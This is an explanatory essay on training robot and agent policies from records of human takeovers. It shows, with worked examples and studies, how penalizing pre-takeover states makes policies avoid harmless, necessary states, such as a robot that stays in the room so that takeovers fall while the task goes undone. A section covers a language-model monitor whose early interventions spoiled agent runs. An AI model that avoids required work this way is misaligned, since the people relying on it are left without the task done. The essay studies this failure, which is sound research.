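# How policies trained on human takeovers learn to avoid harmless states

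## Learning from takeovers, and how a harmless state comes to be blamed

People often supervise robots, self-driving cars and software agents, and can stop them or take control. Researchers use records of these takeovers to train the next version of the system. Collecting the records takes little extra effort, because the person has to be there for safety anyway. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) recorded a small wheeled robot driving on sidewalks for six hours, over 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 takeovers. They trained the robot on its camera images, its steering commands and a flag showing whether a person had switched its autonomy off.

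Human supervisors sometimes take over early, on a hunch, before anything has gone wrong. If the training rule penalizes the states just before every takeover, the trained system can learn to avoid safe states that its task requires.

### States, rewards and values

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *state* is the situation at one moment. For a wheeled robot, it includes the robot's position, heading and speed and the obstacles around it. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as a steering command, and a *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The action changes the state, the sensors measure the result, and the policy chooses again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of learning robots around this closed loop. Robots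 under supervision usually begin with a *prior policy*, which engineers have trained on human demonstrations of the task.

A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to a step, high for what the designer wants and low or negative for what they don't. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty ten steps ahead still counts for about 90 percent of its full value.

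The *value function* adds these up. The value of a state s is the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A companion function, Q(s, a), gives the same sum when the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. In practice nobody knows these functions exactly, so a neural network, often called the critic, learns to estimate them. A state has a low value if bad things tend to follow it, even if nothing is wrong with the state itself.

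### The supervision loop

In the sidewalk study by Kahn and colleagues, the robot drove under its current policy while a person walked behind with a remote control. If the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so, the person switched off its autonomy, drove it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. The researchers then retrained the model on all the data logged so far and sent the robot out again.

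Other laboratories use the same loop with different controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let a driver take back control of a test car by turning the steering wheel and return control by pressing a button. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had operators watch a simulated robot arm in a web browser and steer it whenever they chose by moving a smartphone through the air. The simplest version is an emergency stop, where the person halts the system without demonstrating a better action.

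A takeover involves two human decisions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the supervisor as two functions: a gating function that gives the probability of stepping in at each moment, and a human policy that gives the person's actions once in control. The log records much less than this. At the sandwich-making station studied in *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), it holds a flag that is true while the operator has control. Each unbroken run of true values is one takeover, which starts when the operator judges the state bad and ends when they hand back a repaired state. The flag does not record what the operator was worried about.

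### Copying the correction, or learning from its timing

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, is the standard example of a method that copies corrections. It is named after DAgger, an older method in which an expert supplies the right action for states the learner has visited. Kelly and colleagues assume that the supervisor has a set of safe states in mind. When the car leaves that set, the supervisor takes over, steers back into it and returns control. The policy learns to imitate only the actions from these recoveries, and the car's own steps before the takeover are left out of the training data.

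A policy that copies only recoveries learns to recover, which is a different skill from staying out of trouble. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tested this with a one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 samples of human driving, fewer than the 311 their own method needed, but it weaved jerkily. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Their method drove more smoothly because it used information that HG-DAgger discards. Spencer and colleagues call the human's actions explicit feedback and the choice of when to act implicit feedback. As long as the person does nothing, the car is doing well enough, and a takeover means that it no longer is.

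Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, go further and learn from the timing of takeovers without requiring good corrections. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. It is better to teach the car to avoid that situation than to slam on the brakes. So they attach a penalty to the step before each takeover and use reinforcement learning to seek a policy that causes as few takeovers as possible. The human's driving can be clumsy, provided that the human tends to step in when the policy is doing badly. With a real robot arm and a human operator, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching a 100 percent success rate in about 20 minutes.

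These are good reasons to use the timing, and with emergency stops there is nothing else to use. But unlike a demonstration, the timing has to be interpreted. Spencer and colleagues assume that the person steps in as soon as the car leaves the region of acceptable behaviour. On that assumption, the policy "has clearly failed" by the moment of takeover, and they label the last 15 steps before it as bad. Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot which learns to avoid takeovers will thereby perform its task. This was plausible for their robot, partly because the policy chose only the heading and so could not park on the sidewalk and stay there. A robot that can stop or turn back has more ways to avoid takeovers without performing its task.

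Mandlekar and colleagues interpret the same timing in almost the opposite way. Robot arms often have to get through bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as the last centimetres before a coffee pod slides into its machine. The researchers observed that people tend to take over when the robot has difficulty entering a bottleneck and let go once it is through. They therefore treat a takeover as a sign of a place that the task has to pass through, and their method gives extra weight to the human's actions there. The takeover flag alone is not enough to determine whether the robot should avoid a place or master it.

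### A robot at a doorway

Suppose a robot has to leave a room through a narrow doorway to reach its goal in the corridor outside. A shelf stands just beyond the doorway. The robot's prior policy gets through the doorway without touching the frame, but it sometimes turns too early on the other side and hits the shelf.

The robot first crosses the room and enters the doorway. The doorway is the *harmless precursor*. Collisions often follow it because the robot cannot reach the shelf any other way, but it does not cause them, and a robot that steers properly afterwards passes it safely. Beyond the doorway, the robot turns too soon. This turn is the *mistake*, and a collision follows unless somebody steps in.

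A supervisor who steps in once the robot has begun its bad turn makes a *reactive takeover*. Some reactive takeovers come late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who acts only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled. A nervous supervisor who has watched the robot hit the shelf before makes an *anticipatory takeover*, taking the controls while the robot is still in the doorway. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between reactive correction, which responds to the robot's visible behavior, and proactive correction, which comes before an error that the operator expects. Their operators can see the error coming because they wear a headset that displays the robot's next planned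 movements, while the supervisor at the doorway can rely only on memories of earlier collisions.

Studies report takeovers both at narrow passages and out of nervousness. *APPLI* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a person following a wheeled robot through an obstacle course who intervened because the robot was not entering a narrow corridor smoothly. The paper classes this as a takeover that improves performance, as distinct from one that a person has to make, for example to prevent an imminent collision. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers reported taking over out of discomfort or distrust before the car had begun a manoeuvre. The paper notes that some of these takeovers might have been unnecessary.

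If the nervous supervisor takes over in the doorway, drives the robot through, steers it around the shelf and hands back control, a method that copies corrections gets a demonstration of how to go through the doorway. But if the method treats the takeover as disapproval, it penalizes the step that brought the robot into the doorway, which teaches the robot to avoid it.

Training on both the supervisor's driving and the bad label reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The supervisor's driving demonstrates what to do from the doorway onwards, while the bad label applies to the robot's own approach. A policy could in principle learn exactly what to do in the doorway and also learn not to go there. If the supervisor had pressed an emergency stop instead, there would be no demonstration to offset the bad label.

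### Where the blame goes wrong

The supervisor at the doorway takes over to prevent a turn that the robot has not made yet. The turn therefore never appears in the log, and a rule that assigns a penalty to a logged step will penalise the doorway instead. In a reactive takeover, which happens after the mistake, the log includes the mistake close to the penalty.

The takeover also removes the evidence that could show the doorway was harmless. If the supervisor had waited, the robot might have turned correctly, and the log would show a safe passage. Once the human is driving or the run has ended, the log is the same whether the supervisor prevented a collision or interrupted a good run. Supervised software agents have a similar problem. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interventions in an agent's first steps often occur in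 runs that were already going well.

Kelly and colleagues point out that a human expert also perceives much that the learner's sensors do not detect. The supervisor may be reacting to the shelf, to a person walking down the corridor or to last week's accident. If the robot's observations include none of these, the door frame may be the feature that best predicts a takeover in its data.

The doorway can still be blamed when takeovers are reactive. Many training rules assign blame to a stretch of steps before the takeover, called the *blame window*, and a long enough window reaches back past the bad turn. Sa and colleagues describe an extreme case, a textbook rule that gives every frame of a failed run a value of zero. A network trained this way learns that uneventful frames from early in the run predict failure. Their own labels begin 1.5 seconds before each takeover, because operators react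 late. This shift makes sense for a reactive takeover, but for an anticipatory one it moves the blame further from the mistake the supervisor feared.

### What counts as the failure

An *overcautious policy* is one that, after training on takeovers, keeps the robot out of a state that it could pass through safely and that its task requires. In the example, the robot stays in the room. To count as overcautious, the robot must be able to get from the doorway to the goal without trouble, and the goal must be impossible or much harder to reach without the doorway. The takeovers must also have caused the avoidance, which is easiest to establish when the policy entered the doorway before retraining but does not afterward.

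This definition excludes justified caution. A robot that slows down in the doorway has learned something useful, and so has one that avoids a doorway too tight for it to make the turn beyond. A robot that could learn the turn but hasn't yet is a harder case. Avoiding the doorway prevents collisions for now, but if the robot still avoids it when training ends, the training has failed, because the mistake was in the turn and could have been corrected.

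Overcaution also differs from a failure to learn at all, as when a robot wanders about the room or jams itself against the door frame because it cannot steer. An overcautious robot has learned what the training rule rewarded, so its takeovers fall towards zero while the task goes undone. A falling takeover count therefore cannot show whether training has worked. Gao and colleagues list dependence on human help separately from task performance among the things to assess in a robot.

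*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports this outcome in a simulated moon lander. A programmed supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. Another policy, trained on the same kind of stops but held close to its prior policy, learned to land. The ground was safe to approach and the task required it, so the first policy was overcautious by the definition above. This happened even though the supervisor was not nervous and stopped the craft for descents that really were too fast. Early takeovers can make a policy overcautious, but a penalty on takeovers can do so even when none of them are early.

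## When supervisors take over, and whether trouble would have followed

Blaming the states before a takeover makes sense if the takeover came soon after a mistake and something would have gone wrong without it. Researchers can check the timing by recording when people step in. Finding out what would have happened otherwise is harder, because the takeover changes what happens next.

### Takeovers after a stall

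Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. All of them already knew how to operate a robot remotely. Each person supervised three tasks while the arm was still learning them, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants watched the arm through two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse.

To find out what prompted the takeovers, the researchers measured how well the robot was doing at each step. They trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions as the measure. The only reward was for completing the task, so the value of a state is roughly γᵈ, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would still need to finish.

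They used this measure to test two possible triggers for takeovers. If people react to single bad actions, the robot's latest action before a takeover should score lower than the best available action by more than usual. If people react to a lack of progress, the value should have stopped rising over the last k steps, so that V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) is close to zero or negative.

The latest action was about equally good whether or not the person took over, but progress differed. For every participant and every task, takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the value had levelled off or fallen. Simulated supervisors in earlier research, including the one Luo and colleagues used, reacted only to the current action.

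Even so, progress predicts takeovers only weakly. On data held back for testing, a rule based on recent progress caught 61 percent of takeovers, but only 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the latest action caught 45 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were correct. Alarms raised at random, as often as people took over, scored about 8 percent on both measures, so a takeover was about twice as likely when the progress rule raised an alarm as at a random moment. Some of the takeovers that the progress rule missed may have been anticipatory. Others may have happened because people watching on a screen misjudged how far the arm still had to go.

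The setting also favoured late takeovers. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding partly follows from the instructions. They also had little reason to be nervous, because a simulated arm can't hurt anyone or break anything.

A takeover after a stall is reactive, but it can still lead the policy to avoid a harmless place, for example if the robot hesitates in the doorway and the supervisor loses patience.

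The study also has some evidence on whether the takeovers were needed. By the reference policy's values, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, and the robot's was at least as good in the rest. In 30 percent of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from completing the task than when the person took over. These results don't show that the robot would have succeeded if left alone, since one good action is little evidence of how the rest of a run would go. The reference policy's values may also underrate the actions of people who were following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. Still, a takeover is weak evidence that the robot's latest action was bad.

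### How much the timing varies

The same person may also step in at different moments when shown the same events. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 handling tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and each time marked when they would have taken over. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. One operator was much less consistent than the other. For that operator, 39 percent of the marks differed by 20 to 50 frames, and 13 percent by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

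Those 3.3 seconds are long compared with the single step that Luo and colleagues penalize, or the 1.5 seconds that Sa and colleagues allow for late reactions. A robot moving at half a metre a second covers more than a metre and a half in that time, enough to move the penalty from the far side of a doorway to the near side. Zhang and colleagues built their learning method to tolerate this kind of scatter.

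The experiment measured how far the operators' marks were from each other, but not how far they were from the robot's mistake, so it can't show whether the operators were early or late. The operators were also watching recordings, and by the fifth viewing they may have remembered what was coming. Since every video ended in failure, the experiment provides no evidence about takeovers that interrupt a good run.

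Other evidence suggests that supervisors sometimes take over late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, people supervising simulated cars sometimes delayed without being asked to. They either didn't react in time or saw a mistake developing slowly and waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The researchers also asked for later takeovers as training went on, to imitate a supervisor whose trust is growing, so the study doesn't show how common late takeovers would be without that request. Still, a supervisor standing next to a real robot could plausibly be late for the same reasons.

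The studies that measured when people supervising robots took over found that they mostly did so late or inconsistently. Anyone who claims that a robot avoids a doorway because its supervisor was nervous needs to show that the supervisor stepped in early, because a blame window that reaches too far back from a late takeover would produce the same avoidance.

### Takeovers out of caution on the road

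Early takeovers are better documented in driving, where supervisors have good reason not to wait because a mistake can kill. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports that companies testing automated driving systems must file in California. These reports record disengagements, when the automated system stops driving because either the driver took over or the system gave up control. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, human drivers initiated 86 percent of disengagements on average, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". The reports don't show how many were precautionary, because only 4 percent of them contain distinct descriptions from testers.

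Drivers describe this caution in interviews. One of the 103 Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* recalled waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic. The driver did not know whether the car would accelerate hard enough and was "just not willing to find out", so the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver also recalled someone saying that the car would have made the turn, but that it looked scary. This is almost exactly the case of the nervous supervisor at the doorway. Interviews can establish that such takeovers happen, but not how often.

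*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest set of measurements, collected from 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The drivers were using ordinary driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Each record has video and sensor data from the ten seconds before the takeover and the ten seconds after it.

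In about 60 percent of these takeovers, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop, for example at a red light. Many of them are not evidence that the car had been driving badly, since the driver wanted to do something else or the assistance could not handle the next manoeuvre. A rule that penalized all takeovers alike would penalize approaching junctions, even though cars have to pass through them.

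Wang and Zhou set these cases aside and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping to its lane or following another vehicle. They measured danger by *time to collision*, the time left before the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In half of the takeovers where the gap was closing, this time never fell below 12.8 seconds during the five seconds before the driver took over.

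These drivers took over before the last moment, but the danger often kept growing afterwards. The median lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the takeover was 8.7 seconds. In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in at the takeover, the time to collision fell lower afterwards than it had been before. Braking takes time to work, and in cases with braking the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. Many drivers may therefore have stepped in early on a real conflict that was still developing.

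Few of these conflicts became severe. In a separate screening of cars moving faster than a slow jog, time to collision fell below two seconds after 142 of 3,662 takeovers, or about 4 percent. This figure doesn't measure how many takeovers were necessary, because taking over may itself have prevented some close calls. Wang and Zhou say their data do not establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

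They did find a clue to why drivers take over. They fitted a model to how people brake after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have driven during the assisted approach. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a person would. An increase of 0.01 per second in this excess was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. The excess added little to predictions based on speed and distance, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, it suggests that people take over partly because the car is not driving as they would. If so, a car that brakes later than they would, but still safely, would prompt takeovers.

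Some studies keep only the takeovers that turned out to be justified. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers cars that trainees drove remotely with a safety driver on board. It counts 183 takeovers over about 14,292 kilometres, but only those in which the safety driver stepped in appropriately after an error by the remote driver. This makes sense for a study of driving errors, but the figure can't be used to estimate how often takeovers are justified, because the study excluded those that weren't.

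### Replaying the drive without the takeover

A company that owns the driving software can test a takeover more directly, by simulating what the car would have done if nobody had stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo does this. The data cover 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel.

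The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day and computes how the car would have moved over the next few seconds. It then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a collision, because the other road users' recorded movements were reactions to what the human operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably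 have braked. When there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movements with movements from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions. If the two still touch, Waymo counts a contact.

In simulation, 27 takeovers led to a contact. Waymo counts 29 simulated contacts because it includes two real collisions that happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. It expected no injuries in 16 of the 29, while five would have been hard enough to set off an airbag. In more than 99.9 percent of disengagements, the simulation showed no contact.

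The percentage includes every occasion on which automated driving was switched off for any reason, so it doesn't show that fewer than one takeover in a thousand was necessary. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of these occasions had to do with safety. For a learner, the important figure is how many of the safety takeovers prevented a contact, and it can't be worked out from the published counts.

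The number of disengagements depends heavily on what is counted. If the 99.9 percent refers to the same year of driving, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. California counts only certain safety-related disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a campaign group's press release about the state's figures for 2025, lists 174 disengagements for Waymo in about 3.35 million miles, or one every 19,234 miles. The cars, software and roads were different too, so the definition explains only part of the gap. The newer figures don't include simulated outcomes, so it's unclear how many of the 174 disengagements prevented anything.

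The simulations deserve moderate trust. They are more realistic than invented scenarios because everything up to the takeover actually happened, and they cover only a few seconds after it. But their results can depend on assumptions about other people. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulation ended with the wrong-way car hitting the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 miles an hour. If Waymo had assumed an alert driver, the cars might not have collided. The model of other people's behaviour also gives one fixed response to each situation, although real people vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and Waymo was assessing its own cars with models that outsiders can't inspect.

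The simulations also count only physical contact, and only within a few seconds. They record no trouble if the car would have blocked a junction, frightened a cyclist without touching anyone, or made a mistake that took longer to develop. A takeover may therefore have been necessary even if the simulation shows no contact.

Replaying a takeover should be easier for a robot alone in a room, since doorways and shelves do not react to what the robot does. In a simulator like the one Teegavarapu and colleagues used, researchers could save the state at each takeover, then run the policy from that state many times to estimate directly how often it fails.

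### The same task with and without interventions

Researchers can make this kind of comparison with software agents by giving an agent the same task twice and intervening in only one of the runs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox*, with agents built on three language models. The supervisor was a much smaller language model, which they trained to predict from the steps so far whether a run would fail. It did this well, scoring 0.94 on the same accuracy scale, where chance is 0.5.

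When the supervisor put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. An agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the system could intervene up to three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The ranges cover both kinds of intervention, with and without an adjustment to the supervisor's confidence.

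| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
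| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

Interventions never improved results on the first two benchmarks, and they cut MiniMax's success on HotPotQA by at least 25 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues compared the matched runs and found that nearly all the harm came from interventions at the agent's first two steps (steps 0 and 1), in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately if left alone. Every loss they observed on HotPotQA was of this kind. Often the system undid a correct first answer, and the agent took this to mean the answer was wrong and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions until the system had used all three.

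These interventions resemble anticipatory takeovers, because at step 0 the supervisor has seen very little and is acting mostly on a forecast. The forecasts were good on average, but the interventions still did harm. Qwen completed 57 percent of HotPotQA tasks without any interventions and 51 percent under the trained supervisor at its usual threshold. Waiting helped somewhat, as Qwen completed 53 percent when interventions could happen only after step 5.

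The comparison has limits. Language-model agents behave somewhat randomly, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time without any intervention. Two attempts can differ enough that choosing the better of two completed runs would have raised Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 57 to 68 percent. Some of the apparent harm in individual tasks must be chance, but chance can't explain a loss as large and consistent as MiniMax's. The concentration at the first two steps may also partly reflect the benchmark. If many successful runs end almost at once, interventions can only spoil them at the beginning.

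The harm here also came from the interruption itself, and nobody trained the agents on the interventions afterwards. A human supervisor who drives a robot through a doorway usually causes no such harm. The results are still relevant to human takeovers because they give evidence that a supervisor who predicts failure well can interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

### Why the failure rate matters

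Vasudev and colleagues explain their mixed results with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone. Let r be the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of would-be successes that interventions spoil. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

Interventions help on balance only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures they rescue and d is the share of successes they spoil. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89 percent of the time. Interventions rescued about 12 percent of its failures and spoiled about 56 percent of its successes, so the break-even failure rate was about 82 percent. The interventions therefore helped on balance, because only about 11 percent of runs would have succeeded without them.

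The same arithmetic applies to what a learner can infer from a takeover. Suppose a supervisor takes over in half of the runs that would have failed and in 10 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. If 80 percent of runs would have failed, the two kinds of takeover occur in 40 and 2 percent of all runs, so about 95 percent of takeovers come in runs that would have failed. If the robot improves until only 10 percent of runs would have failed, the figures become 5 and 9 percent, and only about 36 percent of takeovers come in runs that would have failed.

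The supervisor in this example has not changed, but the takeovers have become less reliable as signs of trouble because the robot has improved. A training rule that penalizes every takeover equally will increasingly penalize runs that were going well. Supervisors may partly offset this if they relax as they come to trust the robot. But someone who remembers an early crash at the shelf may stay just as nervous long after the robot has learned to make the turn.

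## How training rules pass blame to earlier steps

The training rule affects how much harm an unnecessary takeover does. A rule can label a step as bad directly. If the policy learns through a value function, the steps that led to the bad one lose value too. Because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, a bad label on one state can also count against states that merely look like it.

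To compare the rules, suppose the robot in the doorway example acts ten times a second. It crosses the room in steps 1 to 20 and is in the doorway in steps 21 to 25. It begins its bad turn at step 31 and would hit the shelf at step 40. The nervous supervisor takes over at step 22, and a supervisor who waits for the mistake takes over at step 34.

### A penalty that travels back through the value function

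The simplest rule, used by Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, including the steps that the human drives. The early takeover therefore puts the −1 on step 21, which took the robot into the doorway. The later takeover puts it on step 33, in the middle of the bad turn.

The critic then carries the penalty backwards. For each logged step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that followed:

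Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ that the robot could take there.

This example uses the later takeover and assumes for now that the robot has no choice of action between the doorway and the turn. Step 33 has a value of −1. Step 32 earns a reward of 0 but leads to step 33, so with γ = 0.95 its value becomes −0.95. Step 31 gets −0.95², or about −0.90. Step 23, ten steps before the penalty, gets −0.95¹⁰, or about −0.60. The robot was still in the doorway at step 23 and had done nothing wrong, but that step receives about 60 percent of the penalty.

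Luo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which carries the penalty further back. Runs on their real robot lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds. Along a fixed path, a penalty on the last of those 50 steps would reach the first at about 61 percent of its strength, so discounting alone does little to keep the blame near the takeover.

The penalty stays with the turn because the robot could go straight at step 31 instead. Once the critic has learned that going straight leads to no takeover, the best value available at step 31 is 0, so the penalty no longer passes back to the doorway. But the type of algorithm that Luo and colleagues used estimates the next value from the actions its current policy would take, which aren't always the best ones. The doorway therefore keeps some blame for as long as the policy still turns too early, and loses it as the turn improves.

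With the early takeover, improving the turn doesn't help, because the penalty is part of the reward for entering the doorway. If the supervisor takes over on half of all entries, the average penalty for entering is at least 0.5, however well the robot would have steered afterwards. This blame doesn't spread far into the room, because a robot in the room can stay there without penalty. The critic therefore learns to rate staying in the room above leaving it.

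Pronovost and colleagues state the general principle that a policy that avoids all takeovers must also avoid any action that leads to a state where a takeover is inevitable, even if the action itself never prompts one. Blame therefore passes back to the last point at which the robot could have avoided the takeover.

### Why the rule works with some unnecessary takeovers but not others

Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy trained with their rule will perform nearly as well as the supervisor or better. The important assumption is about when the supervisor takes over. Their simulated supervisor uses a reference value function to compare the robot's action with its own. If the robot's action is worse by more than a set margin, the supervisor takes over with high probability, typically 0.95. Otherwise it takes over with probability 0.05.

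This supervisor also makes unnecessary takeovers, but they are equally likely after every acceptable action in every state, so they don't make one place look worse than another. The proof doesn't cover the nervous supervisor, whose unnecessary takeovers happen mostly in the doorway and follow the action that the task requires.

When the assumption holds, the rule can recover a whole route from takeovers alone. Luo and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid, where a program could compute every value exactly. After 20 rounds of takeovers, the learned values were high along the desired route and low elsewhere, although the learner had never seen the task's reward. In their larger simulations, the trained policies performed worse when they gave the supervisor a less accurate value function.

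### When ending the run acts as a penalty

An emergency stop can train the robot to avoid the actions that led to it, even without a negative reward. The log ends at the stop, and the training program can treat this as a true end, after which the robot could have received no more reward. Or it can treat the stop as a break in the recording and use the critic to estimate what would have followed. If e is 1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 otherwise, the critic's target is −e for a true end and −e + γV(s′) for a break.

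Pronovost and colleagues tried the true-end version on their simulated moon lander with the takeover penalty set to zero. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. When a run was stopped, the policy lost all the reward it would have collected later, which in this method came from staying close to the prior policy. Deleting the penalty therefore doesn't necessarily remove the blame. At the doorway, a robot that earns any reward for continuing would lose that reward each time the supervisor pressed the button.

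### How moving the label changes the result

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also passes blame through a value function, but attaches it to the robot's overruled action instead. The method trains the critic to give that action a value of −1 and the human's action in the same state a value of +1. An update like the one above, but without rewards, then spreads these values to the unlabeled steps.

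Suppose the nervous supervisor takes over at step 22 and drives on through the doorway. Under this rule, step 21, entering the doorway, has no label of its own. It leads to a state where the best action, the human's, is worth +1, so with γ = 0.95 step 21 is worth up to +0.95. Luo and colleagues' rule would give the same step −1.

The effect of the +1 depends on what the supervisor does next. If the supervisor drives exactly as the robot was about to, the +1 and the −1 apply to nearly the same action and largely cancel out. If the supervisor only presses an emergency stop, no human action receives the +1.

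The penalty can also fall after the takeover has begun. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots, whose operators need time after taking over to align themselves with the robot before they can correct anything. Its rule places the penalty at the end of this alignment, when the recovery starts. The critic can still pass the penalty back to earlier steps.

### A bad label for every step in a window

Spencer and colleagues turn their bad labels for the last 15 steps into limits on a learned score. The score Q(s, a) works like a cost, so a higher score is worse, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest score. A threshold B, which they set to 0, separates good from bad. The 15 bad steps should score above B. The car's earlier steps count as good enough and should score B or less. Two losses, known as hinge losses, push the scores to the correct side:

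- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a))

Each loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of the threshold and otherwise grows in proportion to the score's distance from it. Another loss, applied to the steps that the human drives, pushes the score of the human's action below the scores of the alternatives.

The number 15 comes from how the car plans. At each step, the car chooses among 64 preset manoeuvres, each 15 steps, or about three metres, long. Spencer and colleagues reason that a car in a bad state has usually been heading for it over the whole length of a plan. They also considered the human's reaction time, but it was usually much shorter. By the same argument, a robot that plans five steps ahead should have a shorter window.

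In the doorway example, the rule marks steps 7 to 21 as bad after the early takeover at step 22. Those steps are most of the robot's walk across the room. After the later takeover at step 34, it marks steps 19 to 33 as bad. Only three of those 15 steps belong to the turn. The other 12 were harmless, including the entire passage through the doorway. With these distances, the supervisor could keep the doorway out of the window only by waiting until step 41, after the robot has hit the shelf.

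But the method assigns blame only to steps inside the window. Spencer and colleagues call their score Q, but it isn't a value function, and training doesn't link the score of one step to the score of the next. Peng and colleagues count this as a weakness, because the method ignores how steps depend on each other. It does protect harmless precursors more than 15 steps before the takeover, since every state that far back gets a good label, but so does a real mistake.

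Other rules combine a window with a value function. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes several steps before a takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. Reinforcement learning can then pass each penalty back to steps before the window.

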